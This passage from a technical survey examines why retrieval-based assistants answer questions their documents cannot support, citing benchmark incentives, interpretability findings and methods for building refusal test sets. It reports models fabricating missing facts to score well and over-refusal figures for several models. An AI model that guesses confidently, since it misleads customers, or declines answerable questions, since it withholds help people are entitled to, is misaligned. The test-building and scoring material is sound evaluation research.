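V is the number of valid responses to a question. Miscalibration, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier sorted 40% of statements wrongly and δ were 0, the model would give wrong dates at least 2 × 0.40 − 0.005, or about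 79%, of the time.

A related result estimates a pretrained model's minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One bank's fee for a seventh withdrawal is a similar kind of fact, since few texts state it and it can't be inferred from other banks' fees.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text badly. So these errors follow from the aim of pretraining, and later training could in principle remove them. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how benchmarks award marks. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

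p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of success does better. If wrong answers instead lose k points, the expected score of a guess is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), and stating both in the question. Guessing then has a positive expected score only when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The penalty of 4 used by do Rosario and colleagues corresponds to a threshold of 0.8.

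| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −3.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Decline instead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two models are asked 100 questions and both answer the same 60 correctly. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the second model scores 64 points to the first model's 60, so a developer who selects models by that score will choose the second. If each wrong answer loses 4 points, the second model loses 144 points for its 36 wrong answers and finishes at −80.

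Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its marking guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer with invented details. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because a guess still has a higher expected score than declining when the search fails to find the answer.

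#### Replies to the argument

A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), extends the argument from benchmarks to training. It points to reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score a model's answers during training. Raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. This fills a gap in Kalai and colleagues' argument, because a benchmark affects a model only if its developer trains or selects for the score.

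*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the argument alongside a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. If that makes hallucination inevitable, changing how answers are marked can only reduce it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple system could avoid hallucinating by looking up a fixed list of answers, using a calculator for sums and otherwise saying "I don't know". The two positions are compatible because "I don't know" counts as a failure to match the ground truth in the proof by Xu and colleagues. It is often the right reply for a bank's assistant, so the definition used by Kalai and colleagues, which does not treat it as a hallucination, is more relevant there.

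The same paper counters both arguments with evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right. This supports changing how answers are marked, because a penalty can lead a model to decline only if the model can distinguish its weak guesses from its strong ones.

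The mathematics shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how much of a real model's behaviour comes from this incentive. A model shaped only by right-or-wrong marking would never decline. Real models do, so developers clearly reward other things as well. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 12.0% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode.

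### A default of declining inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation, suggests that at least one model declines to answer by default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others before the model produced a word.

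When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it did not recognise, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features inside the model promoted this reply. Features that respond to almost any prompt formatted as a user addressing an assistant activated the group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball".

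The researchers tested this account by changing how active the features were. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the prompt about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening the same features in the prompt about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified".

The suppression can also misfire without any tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined. It had also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known author. In these examples, whether the model answered seems to have depended on how familiar the name was rather than on knowledge of the particular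 fact.

The model's default of declining comes from later training. When the prompt lacked the assistant format, the same model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". So further training can teach a model to decline, although Kalai and colleagues argue that much of the field's grading discourages declining.

This account might also apply to retrieval. Passages repeat the name of the product the customer asked about, and if the repeated name activated features for known things, it could suppress the default of declining even though no passage contains the fact. This would explain why text close to an answer makes models decline less often. But the idea is only a hypothesis, because none of these prompts about people had passages attached. Rayeed and colleagues, who studied the effect of such text, used different models and did not trace their features.

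The account is incomplete even for short questions. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be very strong to change the output. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. A prompt with five passages of 400 to 600 tokens, the size used in *FinRAG-12B*, has 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, not counting the instructions and the question.

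### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers usually train them by rewarding answers that a program can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this made the models it compared worse at noticing that information is missing.

AbstentionBench combines 20 data sets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions with false premises, questions that nobody can answer, and questions about a text that omits a necessary detail. Some of the data sets, including SQuAD 2.0, supply passages. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so a model might have to say how many apples were left without being told how many there were at the start. Another language model judged whether each response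 declined, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered the rate of declining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it had improved accuracy on answerable questions. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

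Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable problems. On unanswerable ones, it declined to answer as often as before or less often, depending on the data set. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem could not be solved but failed to decline it. A system that declined whenever its reasoning expressed doubt could also decline questions it should answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning too, it also marked more answerable questions as declined, particularly for s1.1, a model trained to question itself.

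A separate comparison shows where in training the change occurred, using Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage. Training on example answers, and then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, made the models decline unanswerable questions more often in most categories. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made them decline less often, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, since such rewards resemble right-or-wrong marking. The exception to the early improvement was questions about a text with a missing detail, the kind most like the question about the withdrawal fee. The models declined these much less often after the first stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few of them.

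AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly on questions without retrieved passages. Newer models varied widely in tests from late 2026. Thakur and colleagues plotted how often each model correctly declined against how often it attempted answerable questions. Among the models that no other beat on both measures, the highest rate of correct declining was 87.7%. That model still responded to about one unanswerable question in eight with an answer or an unfounded denial of the question's premise.

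How often some newer models decline depends on the preceding conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models retrieved evidence after a message that suggested an answer. When the message was a confident statement in the assistant's own voice, Gemma declined 31.9 points less often with neutral evidence than it did without a hint, and gpt-oss declined 6.7 points less often. When a user insisted on the answer, gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often and Qwen3.5 21.1 points more often. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which also counted a model as declining when it replied that it could not confirm the user's claim. Nemotron almost never declined, whatever the message. A bank's assistant that has already stated a fee may therefore be less likely to decline when the customer asks about it again. These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning training,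 so they do not show whether it still makes models decline less often.

### Partially related and fully out-of-domain questions

When a system with a banking corpus answers a question about the boiling point of nitrogen, the retrieved passages are probably a minor cause. Banking text contains nothing resembling a boiling point, and in tests by Rayeed and colleagues, a page without a candidate answer made models decline more often. Those pages were still about the drug in the question, so the tests are only indirect evidence about wholly unrelated text. More likely, the system answers because its model has learned the boiling point and its training rewards giving it. If nitrogen is a familiar topic in Lindsey and colleagues' sense, that familiarity would also suppress the model's default of declining.

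Penalising wrong answers would not stop a model from answering when it knows something the corpus lacks. If a model is 99% sure of a boiling point that its documents do not give, its expected score for answering is 0.99 − 9 × 0.01, or 0.90, even with a penalty of 9, so it should answer. The marking proposed by Kalai and colleagues discourages guesses that are probably false, but a closed-corpus system must also withhold true statements that its documents do not support. Only a rule that penalises every unsupported answer, such as the one used by do Rosario and colleagues for their uncovered questions, would reward the model for declining.

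More of these causes apply to the question about the fee for a seventh withdrawal. The retriever supplies a passage about withdrawals and fees that comes close to answering it, and a generator trained on right-or-wrong marks has learned to give a likely figure rather than none. A reasoning model may assume the missing amount and then treat it as given. The evidence is most direct for the effect of the passage, because Rayeed and colleagues produced that effect by changing only the name on the page. The evidence on reasoning comes from comparing otherwise similar models, mostly without retrieval. The argument about grading shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how large it is.

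An assistant can therefore do well on one kind of question and badly on the other. If a bank tests its assistant only with questions about eggs and nitrogen, a good result is little evidence of how well it handles questions about the fee.

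## Building a test set and scoring refusals

A test set for the bank's assistant is a list of questions, each labelled with its kind, the right response and, if it is in-domain, the page with the answer. In-domain questions are easy to write, because a person or a language model can read a page and ask about it. Partially related questions take most of the effort, because they have to sound as though the help pages answer them, and someone then has to confirm that no page does.

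### Why borrowed trivia makes a test too easy

Borrowing unanswerable questions from a public trivia set would save this effort, but such questions test little. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao scored each question in SQuAD 2.0 only by the share of its words that appear in the passage. This score separated questions that the passage answers from unrelated ones at 0.993, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached only 0.573 when crowdworkers had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

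An assistant could therefore decline the question about the boiling point of nitrogen just by counting shared words, without judging whether any page contains an answer. A few such questions are still worth including, because customers ask them and an assistant that answers them has an obvious fault.

Other shortcuts can reveal the labels. On one data set, answerable questions tended to come with more passages, and the number of passages alone scored 0.891. Deleting a passage to make a question unanswerable can create the same difference. The passage count scored only 0.563 on a data set built by deletion, but its sets of passages already varied widely in size. Replacing the deleted passage with a related one keeps the count equal. On another data set, however, the replacements shared fewer words with the question, and word overlap alone scored 0.941. Adding 20 passages to both the answerable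 and unanswerable versions reduced that to 0.510, but a classifier that read the passages without the question still scored 0.743.

The wording of a question can also reveal whether it is answerable. To limit this, Thakur and colleagues produced their answerable and unanswerable questions with the same pipeline. They compared three language models as question writers and kept the one whose two kinds of question were hardest to tell apart by wording. They also dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would hint that the subject was too recent for the corpus.

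### Ways of making unanswerable questions

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called guided hallucination, in which a language model invents facts that a document might have contained. The model first lists the document's main claims, and a program replaces a third of them with the word "missing". The model then fills the gaps without seeing the document, so it has to make up claims that fit. The program repeats this for each remaining third, and runs the whole cycle about three times. The model then removes any claim that the document supports, writes one question about each remaining claim, and discards questions that the document answers. On the bank's page about withdrawals, the model might invent the claim that a seventh withdrawal costs $5 and turn it into the question about the fee.

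The researchers applied this method to 2,000 news articles from 2024, at a cost of about $80. They then used each unanswerable question as a search query over all the articles. Depending on the retriever, the article behind the question came first for 46 to 56% of questions and in the top ten for 75 to 85%. A generator would often receive the text that makes the question look answerable. The method's main weakness is that its filters check each question only against its own article, and another article may contain the answer. Some questions also include an invented premise. One example is how a football player's catching ability influenced a team to choose him "despite his lack of speed". A good reply to such a question might need to challenge the premise as well as decline to answer.

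*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of request with its UAEval4RAG framework, which has six categories: vague requests, false premises, nonsense, requests for a format the system can't produce (such as a photo), harmful requests, and "out-of-database" requests, which are relevant to the corpus but have no answer in it. For the first five, a language model reads a random passage and a definition of the category, writes a request and explains why it fits. A second prompt checks the result. For out-of-database requests, the pipeline extracts key phrases from the corpus, collects recent news about them and writes a question from each news article. It then retrieves passages from the corpus and checks that none contains the answer.

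The out-of-database category, which is closest to the question about next March's mortgage rate, was one of the easiest. In one setup, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of these requests but to only 17% of the vague ones. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 95% and 30%. News articles may also be too far from the corpus to make a hard test. For example, an article about the bank's new chief executive mentions the bank but doesn't resemble any help page.

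*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for making questions, called CRUMQs, that each require several passages. The pipeline extracts topics from the corpus, collects recent articles on those topics and forms groups of two to six passages, with at least one from outside the corpus. A language model then writes questions that use every passage in a group. A question is fully unanswerable if all its passages come from outside the corpus and partly answerable if some come from the corpus, like the earlier question about replacing a lost card and having it delivered to Peru. The pipeline checks that the top ten passages from the corpus don't answer the question. It also discards questions that take the wrong number of steps and rates the rest on six criteria, including whether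 the answer is correct and unique.

Liu and colleagues call a question "cheatable" if a model can answer it without connecting the facts that the question combines. Suppose a customer asks for the overdraft limit on the account that pays 2.5%. If only one help page mentions an overdraft limit, the assistant can copy the figure without finding out which account pays 2.5%. The researchers measured cheatability by testing how well models do without connecting facts, then dividing that score by the score on the normal task. The ratio reached 96.7% for an earlier benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, but no more than 23.6% for the new questions, called CRUMQs. Models also scored far lower on the normal task with CRUMQs, at most 31.9 compared with 84.4 for MultiHop-RAG, even when given all the source passages, so some of the new questions may be unclear.

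A question can be uncheatable in this sense and still have an answer that the model remembers. Without the outside articles, systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 12 to 19% of the CRUMQs and 26 to 39% of the questions made with UAEval4RAG. A closed-corpus test should count answers from memory as unsupported, but if an answer came from a corpus passage that the check missed, the question's label is wrong. A test builder should therefore look for the source of every correct answer to a supposedly unanswerable question.

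### Confirming that no page has the answer

Checking only the top few retrieved passages for an answer can build the retriever's mistakes into the test. Suppose a page gives the withdrawal fee, but the retriever misses it, so the question enters the test set as unanswerable. If the assistant uses the same retriever, it will probably miss the page too, decline, and receive credit for a false refusal.

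Thakur and colleagues reduced this risk by searching the corpus for the fact as well as the question. A sentence such as "a seventh withdrawal costs $5" may resemble the page that gives the fee more closely than the customer's question does. A separate language model read ten passages from each search, and the researchers then checked every unanswerable question against the corpus themselves. They removed 21 malformed questions and found none that the corpus answered.

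A bank can test its assistant by giving it only last year's help pages and asking questions written from pages added since. The bank thought these topics worth explaining, so the questions are likely to resemble what customers ask. However, the new pages may repeat old facts, so the bank still needs to check that last year's pages don't answer the questions.

A builder can also take an answerable question and delete its answer from the corpus. Foo and colleagues automate this in an open-source library called Know Or Not:

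1. A language model splits each sentence of the source documents into single facts.
2. It writes one question and answer from each fact.
3. One filter removes pairs that share too many distinctive keywords with others. Another compares embeddings and keeps only pairs that differ enough in meaning.
4. For each test, the program removes the question's own pair and lets the assistant use all the others, a method known as leave-one-out.
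5. A language model judges whether the assistant declined and, if it answered, whether it was right. People check a sample of these judgements.

The filters are meant to ensure that no other pair contains the deleted fact. They also remove many near neighbours that could mislead an assistant, so the test may be easier than one on real help pages, which repeat and overlap. The test is also less realistic because its corpus consists of short questions and answers rather than pages.

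Foo and colleagues used the library to build PolicyBench, which has 331 questions about government policy in Singapore. With the answers deleted, GPT-4o declined 1.8% of questions when given a basic prompt and no passages. It declined 60.7% when given five retrieved pairs and an instruction to rely only on them. In the second setting, only a third of the answers it gave were fully or partly correct. These tests don't measure false refusals, because every question lacked its answer. To measure those, a builder has to restore the deleted pairs and ask the questions again.

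Deletion is harder when the corpus states the same fact in several places. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a test that deletes the Wikipedia articles containing the answers. A strict filter for eligible questions left only 257 from Natural Questions, a large set of real search queries. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports a useful check called "gold leak", the share of questions that a system still answers correctly after the deletion. On one data set, it was 3.0% for one system and 3.8% for another.

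The table compares the size of each question set and how far people checked it.

| Source | Unanswerable questions | Where the method looks for an answer | Human check of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ELOQ* | 10,218, with 9,052 answerable ones | The source article only | 94.9% of 216 labels correct |
| UAEval4RAG | As many as the user requests | Retrieved passages, for out-of-database requests | 92% of 100 requests correct in each of two data sets |
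| Liu and colleagues | 3,048 | Top ten passages | Review of a subset, with no rate given |
| Foo and colleagues | 331 | Nowhere: filters and deletion should remove it | None reported for the questions |
| Thakur and colleagues | 300, with 700 answerable ones | Ten passages for the question and ten for the fact | All unanswerable questions reviewed |

### A procedure for the bank's help pages

These methods suggest the following procedure for the bank:

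1. Save a dated copy of the help pages and use it as the test corpus.
2. Write in-domain questions from as many pages as possible, in customers' words, and record the page that answers each one. Thakur and colleagues allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page, so that a few long pages did not dominate.
3. Write partially related questions from newer pages and from details that existing pages leave out, using the ELOQ method if ideas run short. Include some two-part questions, false premises and vague questions, and record the right response to each.
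4. Add a smaller number of fully out-of-domain questions.
5. For every question that the assistant should decline, search for both the question and its likely answer, using keywords and a different retriever from the assistant's. Then have a language model read the whole corpus in batches. The imaginary bank built by Shi and colleagues has about 195,000 tokens of documents, which makes 39 batches of 5,000.
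6. Ask someone who maintains the pages to confirm each label, and repeat the check when the pages change.
7. Try to predict the labels from word overlap alone, and from the questions alone. If either works well, rewrite the questions.

The number of questions depends on how precisely the bank wants to know each error rate. A formula from Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, gives a safe minimum for a single round of testing:

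n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured rate and the true one, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For a 95% chance of being within 10 percentage points, δ is 0.05, ε is 0.10 and n is 185. Getting within 5 points takes 738 questions. The formula holds for any error rate, but if the rate is near 10%, the usual approximation requires only about 140 questions for a margin of 5 points. The same approximation gives a margin of about 12 points for 25 questions, the number of "adjacent" questions in the Harry Potter test described earlier.

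Published test sets differ in their share of unanswerable questions, with about half in ELOQ and 30% in the set by Thakur and colleagues. A reasonable start for the bank would be 200 in-domain questions, 150 partially related ones and 50 fully out-of-domain ones. Most of the unanswerable questions in this split are partially related because those are harder and more varied. Fifty out-of-domain questions are enough to reveal a serious fault, but even if the assistant declines them all, its true error rate on such questions could be as high as 6%.

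### Deciding whether a reply declines

Most researchers use a language model as a judge to classify each reply before they calculate any rates. For the ELOQ questions, a judge given only instructions agreed with people on 87.6% of replies. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised this to 97.4%, and taking a majority vote of three runs raised it to 98.2%. Judging whether a reply is acceptable is harder than judging whether it declines, and the three judges tested for UAEval4RAG agreed with people about acceptability 81 to 84% of the time.

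The judge also needs a rule for mixed replies. With the *ELOQ* prompt, the judge fails a reply that attempts an answer at any point, even if the reply later says that the document has none. This rule suits the question about the withdrawal fee, because a customer may remember the "$5" and miss the caveat. But it would wrongly fail a reply that explains how to replace a lost card and then says that the pages give no delivery time to Peru. Each part of a two-part question therefore needs its own label. Changing the judge model can erase a difference between two systems, so comparisons should use a single judge, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

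### The error measures

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 400 questions in the proportions above. To keep the example simple, assume the assistant should decline every partially related question.

| Kind of question | Assistant answers | Assistant declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Partially related | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Fully out-of-domain | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 241 | 159 | 400 |

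The assistant should have declined 200 questions. It declined 139 of them and answered 61. It also declined 20 questions that the pages answer.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-answer rate | Share of questions it should decline that it answers | 61/200 = 30.5% |
| False-refusal rate | Share of in-domain questions that it declines | 20/200 = 10.0% |
| Precision of declining | Share of its refusals that are right | 139/159 = 87.4% |
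| Recall of declining | Share of questions it should decline that it declines | 139/200 = 69.5% |
| F1 of declining | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 77.4% |

Recall and the unsupported-answer rate add up to 100%, so a report needs only one of them. None of these measures reflects whether the 180 answers to in-domain questions are correct. If 171 are, and every answer to an uncovered question counts as wrong, selective accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) is 171/241, or 71.0%. Coverage (the share of questions answered) is 241/400, or 60.3%. If the assistant has an adjustable threshold, a risk-coverage curve shows how errors change with coverage.

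#### Declining everything

An assistant that declines every question is useless, but it can score well if most of the test questions are unanswerable. The table compares it with the earlier assistant on two sets of 200 or more questions, assuming the earlier assistant's error rates stay the same.

| Test set | F1 of the assistant above | F1 of declining everything |
|---|---|---|
| 200 in-domain, 200 to decline | 77.4% | 66.7% |
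| 20 in-domain, 180 to decline | 81.5% | 94.7% |

On the second set, declining everything is also the right decision 90% of the time, while the assistant above decides correctly about 72% of the time. The problem shows only in the false-refusal rate, which is 100%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which measures how fine-tuning affects refusals, uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. This lowers the score for declining everything, but its F1 is still 66.7%.

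Precision also changes when the assistant goes into use, because customers will not ask the kinds of question in the test's proportions. If s is the share of questions that the assistant should decline, then

precision = s × recall / (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-refusal rate)

If only 5% of customers' questions lack an answer in the pages, the same assistant's precision falls from 87% to about 27%, so nearly three in four of its refusals would be false.

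Combining the kinds of unanswerable question into one rate causes a similar problem. In the example, the assistant answered 40% of the partially related questions but only 2% of the fully out-of-domain ones. If the test set had 50 partially related questions and 150 fully out-of-domain ones, its unsupported-answer rate would be 11.5% instead of 30.5%. A report should therefore give a separate rate for each kind, with the number of questions behind it. A builder can then weight the rates by the mix of questions that customers ask.

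Weighted totals across both tasks need similar care. UAEval4RAG's joint score gives 70% of the weight to correct answers and 30% to acceptable responses to unanswerable requests. A system that answered every in-domain question correctly and never responded acceptably to an unanswerable one would score 70%. The researchers do advise users to choose their own weights.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues make unanswerable questions by adding defects to question-passage pairs that models can already answer. They wrote 176 instructions for doing so, covering six kinds of defect. The table illustrates each kind with an invented example about a bank.

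| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "What is the limit?", when the passage gives two limits |
| Contradiction | One sentence gives a fee of $5 and another gives $7 for the same service |
| Missing information | The passage no longer states the fee |
| False premise | The question asks why the bank ended a service that, by the passage, it never offered |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average fee on all accounts, but the passage covers only two |
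| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which account is nicest, but the passage lists only fees |

Each defect comes in three intensities. A model should still answer at low intensity, where the flaw is slight, and decline at medium and high intensity. In an example from Muhamed and colleagues, the original question is when the East India Company took control of India, and according to the passage it gained a foothold there in 1611. The damaged version refers only to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, which makes the question ambiguous. The original is also doubtful, because gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control. A test can inherit faults like this from its source data.

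The researchers started from 100 questions with one document each and 100 questions with ten passages each, all of which leading models had answered correctly. Four language models produced damaged versions, and a version entered the test only if all four approved it. On the single-document questions, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own work but only 82.1% of one another's, so a single model would have been a poor check. The final sets contain 1,600 single-document items and 1,506 multi-document items. An expert reviewed 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

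The test covered more than 30 model versions. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document, by Claude 4 Sonnet, and 47.4% with several, by DeepSeek-R1. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the code for the right defect, so the remaining 27% and 53% can include questions that the model declined for the wrong reason. GPT-4o declined 95.7% of the single-document questions that called for refusal but chose the right code for only 54.1% of those, which works out to a refusal accuracy of about 52%.

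Scoring should record both whether the assistant declined and whether it gave the right reason. An assistant that declines for the wrong reason still avoids giving an answer the corpus doesn't support, but the reason matters when it determines the reply. For example, the assistant should ask for clarification if a question is vague, and correct the premise if it is false.

GPT-4o's caution also led it to decline 62.8% of the single-document items that it should have answered. These were lightly damaged versions of items that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The figure reflects its sensitivity to small flaws and may greatly overstate how often GPT-4o would decline ordinary questions about clear help pages. Across models on this set, those that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to decline more items that they should have answered, with a correlation of −0.78.

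Models did best on missing information, the defect most like the question about the withdrawal fee. On single-document items, they gave the right refusal for 76 to 98% of these questions, but no model exceeded 31.1% on questions at the wrong level of detail. Part of the difference comes from models defaulting to "missing information" when uncertain. They often gave it as the reason for refusing ambiguous questions and those at the wrong level of detail, which raised their score on missing information and lowered their scores on the other categories.

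#### Newer models

The models in RefusalBench date from 2024 and 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. Later tests use different questions and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly with RefusalBench's, but they still show large differences between models. *LIT-RAGBench* reports that GPT-5 declined 6.5% of the questions it should have answered, about a quarter of the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters were explicitly told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered 40.0 to 99.3% of such questions, and some also declined more than a quarter of the questions with enough evidence.

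*HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, also scores the reasons for refusals, but with finer categories: the intended reason, a wrong reason, and no specific reason. The same categories could help identify refusals that are right only by accident.

Among the 27 models that Thakur and colleagues tested, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models correctly declined. When models were given no retrieved passages, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 decline correctly less often, and none more often. In place of the lost refusals, the models most often denied that the item in the question existed. When the researchers also counted those denials as declining, their findings on reasoning and release date changed. A bank comparing two models should therefore decide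 how to score a reply such as "we do not offer a travel card" before running the test.

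## Screening questions by their distance from the corpus

A screen measures how far a question's embedding is from the corpus, or from sample questions, and declines the question if it is too far away. This takes almost no extra time.

### A cut-off on the best similarity score

The simplest screen declines any question whose best-matching passage scores below a fixed cut-off. In the earlier example with invented embeddings, a cut-off of 0.6 would separate the egg question from the one about the savings rate. No cut-off could separate the savings question from the one about the withdrawal fee, because their best scores are equal.

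Mohammadian and Nemati tested this screen on the Harry Potter novels, which they split into passages of about 1,000 characters. They used the questions described earlier (100 in-domain, 25 "adjacent" ones about the films, for example, and 50 unrelated). They loosened the cut-off in steps and counted the in-domain questions the screen accepted and the other questions it blocked.

| Cut-off | In-domain questions accepted | Other questions blocked |
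|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 38% | 94.7% (71 of 75) |
| Looser | 55% | 90.7% (68 of 75) |
| Looser still | 67% | 78.7% (59 of 75) |
| Loosest | 82% | 65.3% (49 of 75) |

The last column combines unrelated and adjacent questions, which the screen handled very differently. At the loosest cut-off, it blocked 43 of the 50 unrelated questions (86%) but only 6 of the 25 adjacent ones (24%). It let through 76% of the adjacent questions and 82% of the in-domain ones, so it barely distinguished questions about the films from questions that the novels answer.

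At the strictest cut-off, only four of the 75 questions got through. All four must have been adjacent, because the system answered 16% of the adjacent questions at that setting, which is also four. The screen blocked the other 84%, but it also blocked 62% of the in-domain questions.

With so few adjacent questions, the true share blocked at the loosest cut-off could be from about 11% to 43%, still well below the range of about 74% to 93% for unrelated questions. The generators had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and correctly answered only 17% and 6% of the in-domain questions. Their poor accuracy doesn't affect the screen, which runs before the generator. But the embedding model was small too, and a stronger one might separate the questions better.

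A bigger problem is that the study's first run beat every later setting, accepting 96% of in-domain questions while blocking every unrelated question and 84% of adjacent ones. The recorded changes after that run affected only how the generator wrote its answers, so the screen should have given the same results. Mohammadian and Nemati suspect an unrecorded change to the index but could not confirm it. If the first index was sound, the table exaggerates how many in-domain questions a cut-off must reject. The paper's printed dates are also wrong. They are from 2022, before the models it tests existed, but the journal put it online in August 2026.

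#### Scores across many retrievers

*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) provides better evidence from a much larger test, of 11 retrievers on 28 data sets. It measured how well a retriever's best score separated searches that found at least one relevant document from searches that found none. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 on ordinary search tasks but only from 0.52 to 0.61 on questions that require logical reasoning. A document can match the general meaning of such a question and still fail to meet one of its conditions, as a page on personal accounts might for a question about business accounts.

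Holdcroft and colleagues got better results from the gap between the best and lowest scores in the list. Suppose the best passage scores 0.85 for two questions. If the last passage scores 0.60 for one question, the gap is 0.25, which suggests the retriever found something that stands out. If the last passage scores 0.82 for the other, the gap is 0.03, and the retriever may have found only vaguely related passages.

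On the reasoning questions, the gap raised the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.65. It had a clearer effect on the accuracy of the answers. A system that answered every reasoning question was right 63.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65.8% when it answered only the 10% of questions with the highest best scores, and to 74.1% when it answered only the 10% with the largest gaps.

The gap is worth trying because it takes almost no computation. But these data sets include relevant documents for their questions, so the test measured whether the retriever had missed a document, not whether the corpus lacked one. Help pages could also produce small gaps for answerable questions, because several pages may repeat the same fact and all score highly.

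### Comparing a question with sample questions

A screen can also compare a new question with earlier questions. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) describes one that keeps a set of valid examples and a set of invalid ones, and accepts a question if it is similar enough to the valid set. The similarity threshold is hard to set because the two sets are rarely cleanly separated.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It uses the documents to choose a small number of useful directions in the space of embeddings, and then compares questions along those directions alone. It works as follows:

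1. An embedding model turns each document into a list of 768 numbers.
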